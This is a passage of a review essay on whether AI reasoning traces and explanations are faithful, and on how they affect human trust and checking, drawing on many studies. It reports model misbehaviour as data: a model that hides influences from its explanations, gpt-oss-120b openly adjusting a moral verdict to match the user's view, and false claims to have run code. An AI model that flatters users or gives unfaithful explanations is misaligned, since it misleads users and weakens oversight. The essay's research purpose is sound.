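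A model may also learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict whether an added word or phrase had changed their decisions. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models' explanations still tended to leave the influence out. Rewarding the models for mentioning an addition only when it had mattered raised the correlation between mention and influence to as much as 0.66, but this skill transferred only weakly, if at all, between random additions and users' opinions.

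### Planted hints are easier than general questions

The 35-point gain that Hase and Potts achieved on planted hints, against 2 points on general questions, came from training reasoning traces instead of later explanations. Their score for hints is

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared).

A monitor that attributes every answer to the hint scores zero because it never rules the hint out. By this measure, Qwen3-8B's tendency to attribute answers to the user's opinion would score √(0.84 × 0.18), or about 39 per cent.

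In one example, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband was saving for the morning. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's view in its trace but justified answering no by calling the act minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and the answer should be yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

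The trained model was just as willing to flatter the user, because the training rewarded disclosure, not independence. But someone who read the new trace before the answer would have expected the flattery. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort did not achieve this, as Hase and Potts found that its score on hints stayed roughly flat.

The small gain on general questions did not always come from better traces. On two of the four data sets, a predictor that never saw the trace also improved, so the model's answers themselves had become easier to predict. Training on hints did not help with general questions, nor did training on general questions help with hints. CHIVE's prediction training did carry over from everyday behaviour to hints, perhaps because its examples were more varied, but it required only a yes-or-no answer, not an informative trace.

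### Does a model have an advantage in explaining itself?

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses "privileged access" to mean a model's access to its own workings, which outsiders lack. To test for it, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples of Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and swapping the roles gave the same result. Karvonen and colleagues note that the 2025 paper found that a model had an advantage on its own behaviour, using the same two models but with planted hints, and they are unsure why the results differ.

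The most recent evidence suggests that models have an advantage in identifying their own unexpected behaviour. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3.6-27B with an added "observer" role, trained only to answer questions about the assistant accurately. On tests for behaviour such as flattery and false claims to have run code, the observer's average AUC was 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models from other families, trained on the same data, scored 0.684 and 0.647.

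This comparison may exaggerate the advantage, because a capable outside model scored 0.828 without the training. The two trained outsiders may have done badly for reasons unrelated to access. The assistant also wrote its responses without reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether an observer would be better than a visible trace.

Training changes a model, so a model trained to explain itself might learn to describe how it used to behave. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour while keeping its current behaviour close to the original. Where its current and earlier behaviour still differed, its explanations matched the current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for moral judgements and 63 per cent for refusals. Without that constraint, the trained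 model explained its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour.

### Whose surprise, and when?

CHIVE uses Claude Opus 4.6 to identify unexpected behaviour. With written criteria alone, the model flagged too many dull and similar behaviours, so Karvonen and colleagues repeatedly reviewed its choices by hand and gave it examples to follow. No users recorded what they had expected. CHIVE therefore relies on a model's estimate, shaped by a few researchers' judgement, of what would surprise an informed reader.

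The rules also exclude rare behaviour. An assistant that deletes the wrong file once in 100 attempts would not reach the 30 per cent threshold, although its user would probably be more surprised than the one who asked about randomNum. In their summary of *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers say that most of the behaviours are fairly simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. Explanations might work better or worse for more complex behaviour.

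As with the altered questions, predicting the effect of an edit is easier than predicting the original behaviour. In the randomNum case, the predictor learned that Gemma misstated the range about 87 per cent of the time, and then had to judge whether new names would change that. A user reading Gemma's account of the script for the first time would not know that there was a mistake to explain.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) came closer to testing anticipation. Models were asked to predict their own behaviour in nine sets of tests, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer in each academic subject if the user objected. Predictions based on a description of the situation had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. It was 0.28 when they were asked instead what "capable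 AI agents in general" would do, so the models showed no sign of special insight into themselves.

The models' predictions of their own behaviour from descriptions changed little when reasoning was turned on. When the models saw the exact questions, reasoning helped two of the three leading models tested, but it improved their predictions about AI agents in general just as much. The models also rated their own harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less common than that of a generic agent. The average measured behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour much better, with a correlation of 0.53. A user who wants to know in advance whether an assistant will behave oddly may therefore learn more from how similar models have behaved than from asking the assistant.

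## Judging whether an answer is right with a trace, a summary or a later explanation

People read an assistant's answer and decide whether to use it, but they rarely try to predict it first. If they accept a wrong answer, they are surprised later. In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), participants reported using a model's reasoning mainly to check its output and decide how far to trust it. An explanation can help with this if it makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even if it reveals little about how the model works.

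Palod and colleagues tested this with a raw trace, a summary and two kinds of post-hoc explanation. The maths, physics and chemistry problems came from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The 125 participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but could rarely solve such problems. Each participant judged whether an AI's answers to eight problems were correct, with four right and four wrong. Participants earned $3, plus $0.25 for every correct judgment. Judging was their only task, whereas people in the law-test experiment by Fernandes and colleagues and the hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) had work of their own to do.

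The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer, which came from DeepSeek R1. Another also saw R1's full trace, and a third saw GPT-4o mini's summary of that trace. For the other two groups, DeepSeek V3 wrote explanations from the problem and the answer alone. One of these groups read an argument for the answer, which V3 had to write even when the answer was wrong. The other read arguments both for and against the answer.

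| What people saw | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Gap (points) | False trust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 | 47.3 |
| Trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 | 41.9 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 | 43.6 |
| Post-hoc case for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 | 43.9 |
| Post-hoc case for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 | 40.9 |

The gap is the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones. Someone who accepts 90 per cent of both has a gap of zero, because their trust doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. False trust, as before, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

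### Did traces mislead people?

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces and one-sided post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only the two-sided explanation helps people tell the difference. People accepted wrong answers about as often with a trace as without one, but they accepted right answers much more often. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was as large with the trace as with the two-sided explanation. The conclusion fits one-sided explanations a little better, since they raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but they raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6.

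The paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw only the answer. The paper acknowledges this in a footnote and suggests that these people knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones. If so, the explanations helped. The summary also led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did, so the two-sided explanation was not the only one with this effect.

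One of the paper's scores appears to contain an arithmetical slip that favours the two-sided explanation. The score combines precision, *P*, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, with recall, *R*, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. It gives more weight to precision, for situations where accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*).

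The paper gives a score of 0.606 for the two-sided explanation and 0.589 for the trace. But the precision (0.579) and recall (0.760) it reports for the trace produce a score of 0.608, so the trace and the two-sided explanation are practically level on this measure as well.

### Which differences could be chance

Each acceptance rate comes from only 96 to 100 judgments. The standard error of a rate *p* from *n* judgments, which measures how much the rate would typically vary if the researchers repeated the experiment, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 5 percentage points for *p* = 0.54 and *n* = 100. The standard error of the difference between two such rates is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so differences of up to 14 points can easily arise by chance.

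By this standard, none of the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers is reliable. The largest, between the one-sided and two-sided explanations, is 11.1 points. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points compared with the answer alone, which just meets the standard. But five groups allow ten comparisons, and one of them could well be this large by chance.

The gaps are even less certain, because each depends on two rates. The gap for the trace was 14.8 points larger than the gap for the answer alone, with a margin of error of about 19 points, and 5 points larger than the gap for the one-sided post-hoc case, with a margin of about 18. The true margins are probably wider, because each participant contributed about four judgments to each rate, and someone inclined to trust the AI tends to do so every time.

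Palod and colleagues report no significance tests. Their data support, at most, the conclusion that people who saw only the answer may have been guessing, while those who also saw an explanation did somewhat better than chance. The experiment was too small to show whether a trace is better than a post-hoc explanation.

The benefit may also depend on what the reader already knows. Among people who said they could not solve the problem, 46.7 per cent of judgments were correct with the answer alone, 51.2 per cent with the one-sided case, 56.7 per cent with the two-sided explanation and 58.9 per cent with the trace. Among those who said they knew the answer immediately, the share of correct judgments was lower with the trace (63.6 per cent) than with the answer alone (80.0 per cent). A long trace may distract people who could check the answer themselves, but these groups are even smaller, so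 this explanation is tentative.

### The explanations that people found helpful

After each judgment, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5 per cent of the traces, 64.0 per cent of the summaries, 72.4 per cent of the two-sided explanations and 83.0 per cent of the one-sided post-hoc explanations.

These ratings cannot reflect insight into how R1 reached its answers, because the highest-rated explanations came from a different model that had no information about R1's reasoning. People probably rated how clear the text was. The trace in Palod and colleagues' example contains a derivation of a rule about integrals, then text questioning the rule, a second derivation and finally remarks about how to format the answer. The post-hoc explanation gives much the same solution in the style of a textbook.

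Participants accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent of the time when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7 per cent, against 55.8 per cent), so a trace that makes no sense may be a useful warning. But participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

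### Sources and contradictions

A larger experiment with simpler questions gives clearer evidence about post-hoc explanations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no or either-or questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI system called Theta answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, so the explanations were post-hoc by design.

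| What came with the answer | Agreement with right answers (%) | Agreement with wrong answers (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 3.0 |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible than the right ones. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations made people rely more on Theta whether it was right or wrong. The increase is clear for right answers, but for wrong answers it is only 4.6 points, and chance could produce a difference of roughly 6 points with this many participants.

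Explanations made people less inclined to check wrong answers, even if they did not make people accept many more of them. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65.3 per cent of participants wrote a follow-up question they would have liked to ask. With an explanation, 27.6 per cent did. Participants' average confidence rose from 4.92 without an explanation to 5.47 with one, on a seven-point scale.

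Sources had a better effect, raising agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and reducing agreement with wrong ones by 10, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. Those who opened one rejected wrong answers 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had sources but did not open them. More careful participants may have been more likely to open sources, so this difference does not show how much opening one helps.

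Some explanations contradicted their own answers. Theta's explanation for its wrong answer about Brazil gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction, compared with 83.3 per cent when it did not. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain part of the difference.

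Asking for more explanation may not solve the problem. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again using follow-up requests such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases, people submitted the same answer. Across both rounds, people overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 11 cases, and in 7 of these they had checked sources.

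Reasoning can also mislead AI models that judge answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that weaker models accepted answers, including wrong ones, more often when they saw the reasoning.

### Finding the mistake in a trace

A mistake in a trace can warn people that the answer is wrong, but only if they notice it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether the layout of the reasoning makes mistakes easier to notice. They used 27 problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic that GPT-5 had solved correctly in six formats. For nine of the problems, they made a total of 42 faulty versions by planting one mistake in each, such as a wrong sum or a false premise. They recruited 50 participants through announcements in university classes. In this part of the study, each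 participant examined one problem in all six formats, some of them faulty, and picked the step with the mistake or answered that there was none.

| Format | Mistakes located (%) | False alarms (%) | Willingness to rely on it (1–5) | Chosen as favourite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5 | 7.7 | 4.04 | 22 |
| Smaller questions solved in turn | 90.5 | 20.8 | 3.52 | 22 |
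| Reasoning behind the most common of five answers | 73.2 | 12.5 | 3.37 | 0 |
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 12.5 | 3.32 | 6 |
| A plan, then the solution | 57.1 | 19.2 | 3.88 | 26 |
| A general template, then the solution | 52.2 | 17.4 | 3.54 | 14 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning, the format closest to an ordinary trace, did best on both measures. The most popular format, a plan followed by the solution, was among the worst. Breaking the problem into smaller questions was also popular. It produced the most false alarms, but people found nearly as many mistakes with it as with plain reasoning, so Lim and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them check.

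These percentages come from few judgments. Each participant judged each format once, so each format had at most 50 judgments, split between faulty and correct versions. If 25 people saw the correct version of a format, false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent would mean about two and five people. Participants also saw the same problem six times, so a correct version may have helped them find the mistake in a faulty one.

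The experiment didn't include post-hoc explanations, and participants searched for planted mistakes instead of deciding whether to accept an answer. Its results therefore suggest how a developer might lay out a trace, but they don't establish whether showing a trace is better than explaining the answer afterwards.

People find it harder to notice a missing step in reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), each of 800 participants saw a single AI judgment on whether the conduct in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. The accompanying reasoning was either sound or contained a planted fault. Participants reported an error in 69.0 per cent of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and in 66.3 per cent when it contained invented details, but in only 39.4 per cent when it left out an important step. They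 also reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the sound versions, so some of the errors they reported in the faulty versions were probably false alarms.

Missing steps were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a trace to expose a wrong answer. A reader can notice a gap in an argument, but can't notice a hint like the ones Young planted if the trace doesn't mention it.

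When the reasoning used confident phrases such as "without doubt", the odds that people reported an error were about 39 per cent lower than with neutral wording. Their stated trust hardly changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

### Explanations that argue both sides

After an answer is given, a developer can ask a model to argue both for and against it. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who read both arguments accepted fewer wrong answers than any other group, although the difference could be due to chance.

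The case against an answer may contain little real evidence. In one example, the AI correctly computed an integral as π²/4 − 2. The case against that answer lists possible mistakes, such as a wrong sign that would give π²/4 + 2, but doesn't show that the AI made any of them, so a reader who can't do the integral learns only that mistakes are possible.

In early experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people choose between two answers about a long text that they had not read in full. Showing them an argument for each answer did not help them choose correctly (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, 2022), and neither did adding a round of counter-arguments (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

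Debates between AI models have since produced better results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims before and after hearing from GPT-4o. In 448 sessions, two copies of the model argued opposite sides and answered questions, and accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent. In another 448 sessions, a single adviser argued for one side, which was wrong about half the time, and accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. When the single adviser argued against people who were initially right, only 49.3 per cent of them kept the right answer.

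Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found a similar pattern with little-known scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after they questioned a single adviser. But the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. The percentages correspond to about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent but apparently lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 79.0.

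Hearing both sides is most useful when an AI is often wrong, as in the experiments by Palod, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues, where it was wrong half the time. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT's one-sided explanations gave the right verdict on 78 per cent of the claims people had to check. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read only that explanation judged 35 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 56 per cent for people who read both sides. When it was right, the figures were 87 and 73 per cent, because a convincing argument for the wrong side misled some people who read both. Each group had only 16 people.

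Reading both sides therefore gained 21 points when the AI was wrong and lost 14 when it was right. If *a* is the share of answers that the AI gets right, the gain and the loss balance when

14*a* = 21(1 − *a*),

which gives *a* = 0.6. On these figures, two-sided explanations improve overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The same calculation with the figures from Palod and colleagues gives a balance point of 64 per cent right when the alternative is a one-sided post-hoc case, and 49 per cent when it is a trace.

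The break-even point changes if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the 21 in the equation becomes 210, and two-sided explanations are worthwhile until the AI's accuracy reaches about 94 per cent. This assumes that people would read just as carefully with a more accurate AI, which may not be true.

Showing people the evidence may be better than either kind of explanation. Si and colleagues gave another group Wikipedia passages with no explanation. This group judged 79 per cent of claims correctly where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right and 54 per cent where it was wrong. They did about as well as people who read both sides, or slightly better, but spent an average of 2.5 minutes on each claim, compared with one minute for people who read a one-sided explanation.

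## Trust and performance when people work with reasoning on show

People often read an AI's reasoning while trying to get something done, with their own ideas about the problem and sometimes knowledge the AI lacks. Palod and colleagues asked people only to judge answers, but other researchers have had them solve problems or make decisions with an AI's help. These experiments can show how visible reasoning affects trust and decisions, but not whether the model behaves less surprisingly.

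### Ten law-test problems

Fernandes and colleagues gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools. For each problem, participants had to send a chatbot at least one message, could then ask it as much as they liked, and chose their own answer. One group saw only the chatbot's answer, and another saw a reasoning summary followed by the answer in the same message. The third group saw a full reasoning trace, then a button that revealed the answer.

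The researchers chose problems on which the AI scored 5 out of 10, so copying its answers every time would earn 5 points. After the last problem, participants estimated how many they had solved.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (out of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
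| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Interest and enjoyment (−3 to 3) | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.31 |

Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that both kinds of reasoning would raise scores. Both raised trust, but neither raised scores. People with the full trace solved 0.72 fewer problems than people with only the answer, a difference far too large to be due to chance. All three groups beat the AI's score of 5, so each must have corrected some of its mistakes, but the full-trace group improved on it least.

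All three groups estimated that they had scored about 8. The people shown full traces overestimated their scores the most because they did worse, not because they thought they had done better. They would have been the most surprised if they had received their marks.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 when participants saw only the model's answer, 0.56 when they saw the full trace and 0.59 when they saw the summary, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Seeing the reasoning therefore did not help participants tell which of their own answers were wrong.

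### What else differed between the groups

The lower scores may be due to a difference between models rather than the full trace. GPT-5, which served the other two groups, provides only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group. They picked problems on which the two models scored the same, but gpt-oss-20b may still have answered follow-up questions, such as why option 3 was wrong, less well than GPT-5 would have.

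The button was another difference. Fernandes and colleagues added it so that people would read the trace and think about the problem before seeing the answer, but it also let them skip the answer. Participants rarely mentioned the button in their comments, which suggests it mattered less than the text. Even so, the experiment cannot separate the effects of the trace, the model and the button.

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is much cleaner, because both groups used GPT-5. The summary group scored 0.07 of a problem lower, with a margin of error of about 0.3, so the summary might have helped by up to a quarter of a problem or hurt by a little over a third. Trust was 0.22 points higher with the summary. The summary group spent an average of 59 minutes on the study, compared with 43 for the other group, though some of that time went on extra questions about the reasoning.

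In the full-trace group, 35.3 per cent of participants said they relied on the chatbot as their main source of answers, and 31.1 per cent said they let it guide them through the problem. Another 20.8 per cent said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the chatbot's reasoning, including one who "reasoned through the problem myself" while the chatbot was still working. In the summary group, 27.5 per cent said they relied mainly on the chatbot's answers, and 28.6 per cent said they compared its reasoning with their own.

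Users seem most likely to spot a mistake when they compare the model's reasoning trace with their own thinking. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that chatbots encourage this by asking users for their own thoughts before showing any reasoning. This is plausible, but people who form their own view first can still defer to the AI.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang had 752 people act as hiring managers. For each candidate, participants made a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision, initial or final, so they had a reason to think before seeing the recommendation.

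The participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, learned from the same ten past hiring decisions. For the first 20 candidates, both had ratings from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them the AI did not have it.

The correct decisions came from a formula in which each point of education added 1 to the log-odds of being hired, each point of experience added 1.2 and each point of personality fit added 1.5. The highest rating was four points above the lowest for all three, so personality fit was the most important. The AI had no information about personality fit, so a participant who saw a candidate with a weak CV but an excellent fit had good reason to overrule it.

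One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. Another group saw one reason for the recommendation, and the last group saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information (%) | 88.7 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Agreement with the AI, extra fact (%) | 77.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| Accuracy gained with the extra fact (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

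All three groups overruled the AI more often once they had the extra fact, but the groups that saw its reasoning did so less. This matters because a user with their own reasons for doubt may be the last check before a surprising output takes effect. For example, an agent might propose deleting old customer files that the user knows are needed for a court case. The agent's reasoning about the files' age and size may be sound, but the user still needs to stop the deletion. The hiring experiment suggests that reading such reasoning makes people a little less likely to act on what only they know.

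The effect on agreement was small, at about four percentage points, or less than one decision in 20. The accuracy figures also make the harm look larger than it was, because each is the change in a group's accuracy between the two halves of the experiment. Reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first half, so the groups that saw it had less room to improve. The harm in the second half was therefore at most 2.0 percentage points with brief reasoning and 3.2 with extensive reasoning.

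Visible reasoning moved people towards the AI's judgement in both halves. Chen, Gao and Liang had designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people who had the same information, but less accurate than people who had the extra fact. The shift therefore produced a modest benefit in the first half and harm in the second.

Chen, Gao and Liang also had a model rewrite Gemini's original reasoning, so what participants read was quite unlike a raw trace. For the extensive version, they told the model to give three reasons that supported the final decision, written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they told it to state a clear decision and avoid anything like "difficult to decide". Participants therefore read something close to a post-hoc case for the recommendation, presented as live reasoning.

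A raw trace might have contained doubts or false starts that reminded people of the missing fact. The researchers meant to imitate the tidy reasoning summaries that commercial products show, so the experiment is better evidence about those summaries than about raw traces. It also used invented candidates and gave participants no feedback between decisions, so they could not learn from experience when to overrule the AI.

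### Whether the timing matters

Sun and colleagues tested whether it matters when the reasoning appears. They gave 68 people six factual questions each, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. Depending on the group, the AI's reasoning appeared with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the participant pressed a button.

The researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning for half of each person's questions. They also ended the reasoning with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither. The table shows the effect of each factor separately.

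| | Accepted the answer (%) | Trust in the answer (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with the answer | 89 | 3.92 |
| Reasoning after a delay | 95 | 3.91 |
| Reasoning on request | 88 | 4.03 |
| Correct reasoning | 94 | 4.09 |
| Faulty reasoning | 86 | 3.81 |
| Statement of certainty | 96 | 4.14 |
| No statement | 91 | 3.97 |
| Statement of doubt | 84 | 3.75 |

Timing had no significant effect on acceptance, trust or confidence, while correctness and expressed certainty affected all three. But the experiment was much better at detecting the effects of correctness and certainty, because every participant saw all the versions of those, while only 22 or 23 people saw each timing. The margin of error for a difference in trust between two timings was about 0.4 points, nearly twice the increase that Fernandes and colleagues found with summaries, so the experiment could have missed a timing effect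 as large as that increase.

The study also didn't compare people required to read the reasoning before the answer with people who read it afterwards, which is the most important comparison for assessing the effect of showing reasoning first. Every group had access to reasoning, so the results don't show whether its presence raised trust.

In this experiment, participants could be right to accept an answer with faulty reasoning. In the Miami example, the faulty version places the city in California, then notes that it is on the Atlantic and correctly concludes that it isn't on the West Coast. A participant who spotted the mistake and still accepted the answer would have been right. Participants accepted answers with faulty reasoning less often, which shows that they noticed some of the mistakes but not that they avoided wrong answers.

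### Confident wording and missed mistakes

Statements of certainty or doubt changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, compared with 8 points for the planted mistakes. These statements appeared with both correct and faulty reasoning, so they did not indicate whether the reasoning was correct. Even so, people were more willing to accept an answer when they read "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", regardless of the reasoning that came before it.

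In the moral-reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues, confident wording also made people less likely to report errors. Participants reported an error in 50.4 per cent of cases when the reasoning used cautious words such as "might", and in 40.5 per cent when it used confident words. These averages seem to include cases where the reasoning was sound, in which any reported error was a false alarm. Confident wording may therefore have prevented some false alarms as well as making people miss real errors.

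Expressions of confidence raised trust in the experiment by Sun and colleagues but not in the one by Park and colleagues, possibly because the designs differed. In the first, participants read a separate sentence about the AI's certainty and saw several versions, which made the contrast obvious. Park and colleagues changed words within the reasoning and showed each person only one example.

People lost trust when they found a fault. Among those who saw faulty reasoning, average trust was 1.99 out of 7 for people who reported an error and 3.12 for people who did not, which is close to the 3.23 that people gave to sound reasoning. Missing steps were the fault most likely to mislead people. In 27.5 per cent of those cases, the participant reported no error and gave a high rating for trust or agreement, compared with 14.5 per cent for contradictions and 13.0 per cent for invented details.

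These figures don't show that finding a fault lowers trust, because people who already distrusted the AI may have searched harder. Before rating their trust, participants also had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. Nobody asks people that in everyday use, so they may well miss more errors. And since the AI was judging moral questions, on which reasonable people differ, participants who agreed with it weren't necessarily accepting a wrong answer.

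Expressions of certainty can be useful if they depend on how likely the model is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that an AI's answer was correct. When people read the AI's ordinary explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78, so the explanations left out useful information about which answers were likely to be right.

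The researchers then had the models express low, medium or high certainty. When they analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they found that people's estimates were noticeably better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers did not improve, perhaps because most people didn't know enough to find a better answer than the AI's.

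### Text that reads well

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake the ease of reading a trace, which psychologists call fluency, for an understanding of the problem, and so fail to notice how little they have checked. Some participants' comments fit this explanation. One wrote that the AI "guided me step by step" and increased their confidence in choosing the right answer, although the full-trace group chose fewer right answers than the other groups.

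Fernandes and colleagues tested this idea by examining whether trust or enjoyment could account for people's overestimation of their scores. When they considered the two together, only enjoyment predicted overestimation. But enjoyment accounted for only about 0.07 standard deviations of the full trace's effect, or 0.14 of a problem, which is a fifth of the gap in overestimation between the full-trace and answer-only groups. Enjoyment is also a loose measure of fluency, because the questionnaire covered things like excitement and novelty, and a trace can be novel without being easy to read.

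Steyvers and colleagues provide more direct evidence that people respond to the look of an explanation. They varied the length of explanations for answers that models had already given. With GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words, a typical short one had 34, and a third version only stated how certain the model was. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty. Although the models are old, the finding is about how people respond to explanations.

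In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people also rated, on a seven-point scale, how well each response justified its answer. Responses without an explanation averaged below 3. With an explanation, the average was almost the same for right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51).

Visible reasoning can raise trust even when it has nothing to do with how the AI produced its answer. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people asked a chatbot for advice about a habit and about a difficult feeling. Before the advice appeared, some participants saw a panel of "thinking" for five seconds, which emphasised either expertise or emotional support. The researchers generated this text separately and used the same advice prompt for everyone.

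Ratings of understanding and trust averaged 71.6 out of 100 when the panel emphasised expertise and 61.7 when there was no panel. People without a panel did not have the same five-second wait, which may explain some of the difference. One participant took the panel as confirmation that the chatbot had used sources it considered reliable. The emotional panel did not significantly raise these ratings, but it made the chatbot seem warmer.

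The emotional panel led some participants to expect advice as sympathetic as the thinking, and they were surprised when it was as plain as everyone else's. One complained that the thinking had "suggested that it would give me a lot more empathetic and personalised answer". Visible reasoning is supposed to reduce such surprises, but here it caused them because the text shown first had played no part in producing the advice. Researchers have found less extreme forms of this unfaithfulness in real traces.

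### Persuasion and the effort of checking

Reasoning might also raise trust by persuading people. If so, stronger arguments should raise it more. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this with 320 people, who predicted whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o gave each person its predictions, either alone or followed by post-hoc explanations that were neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

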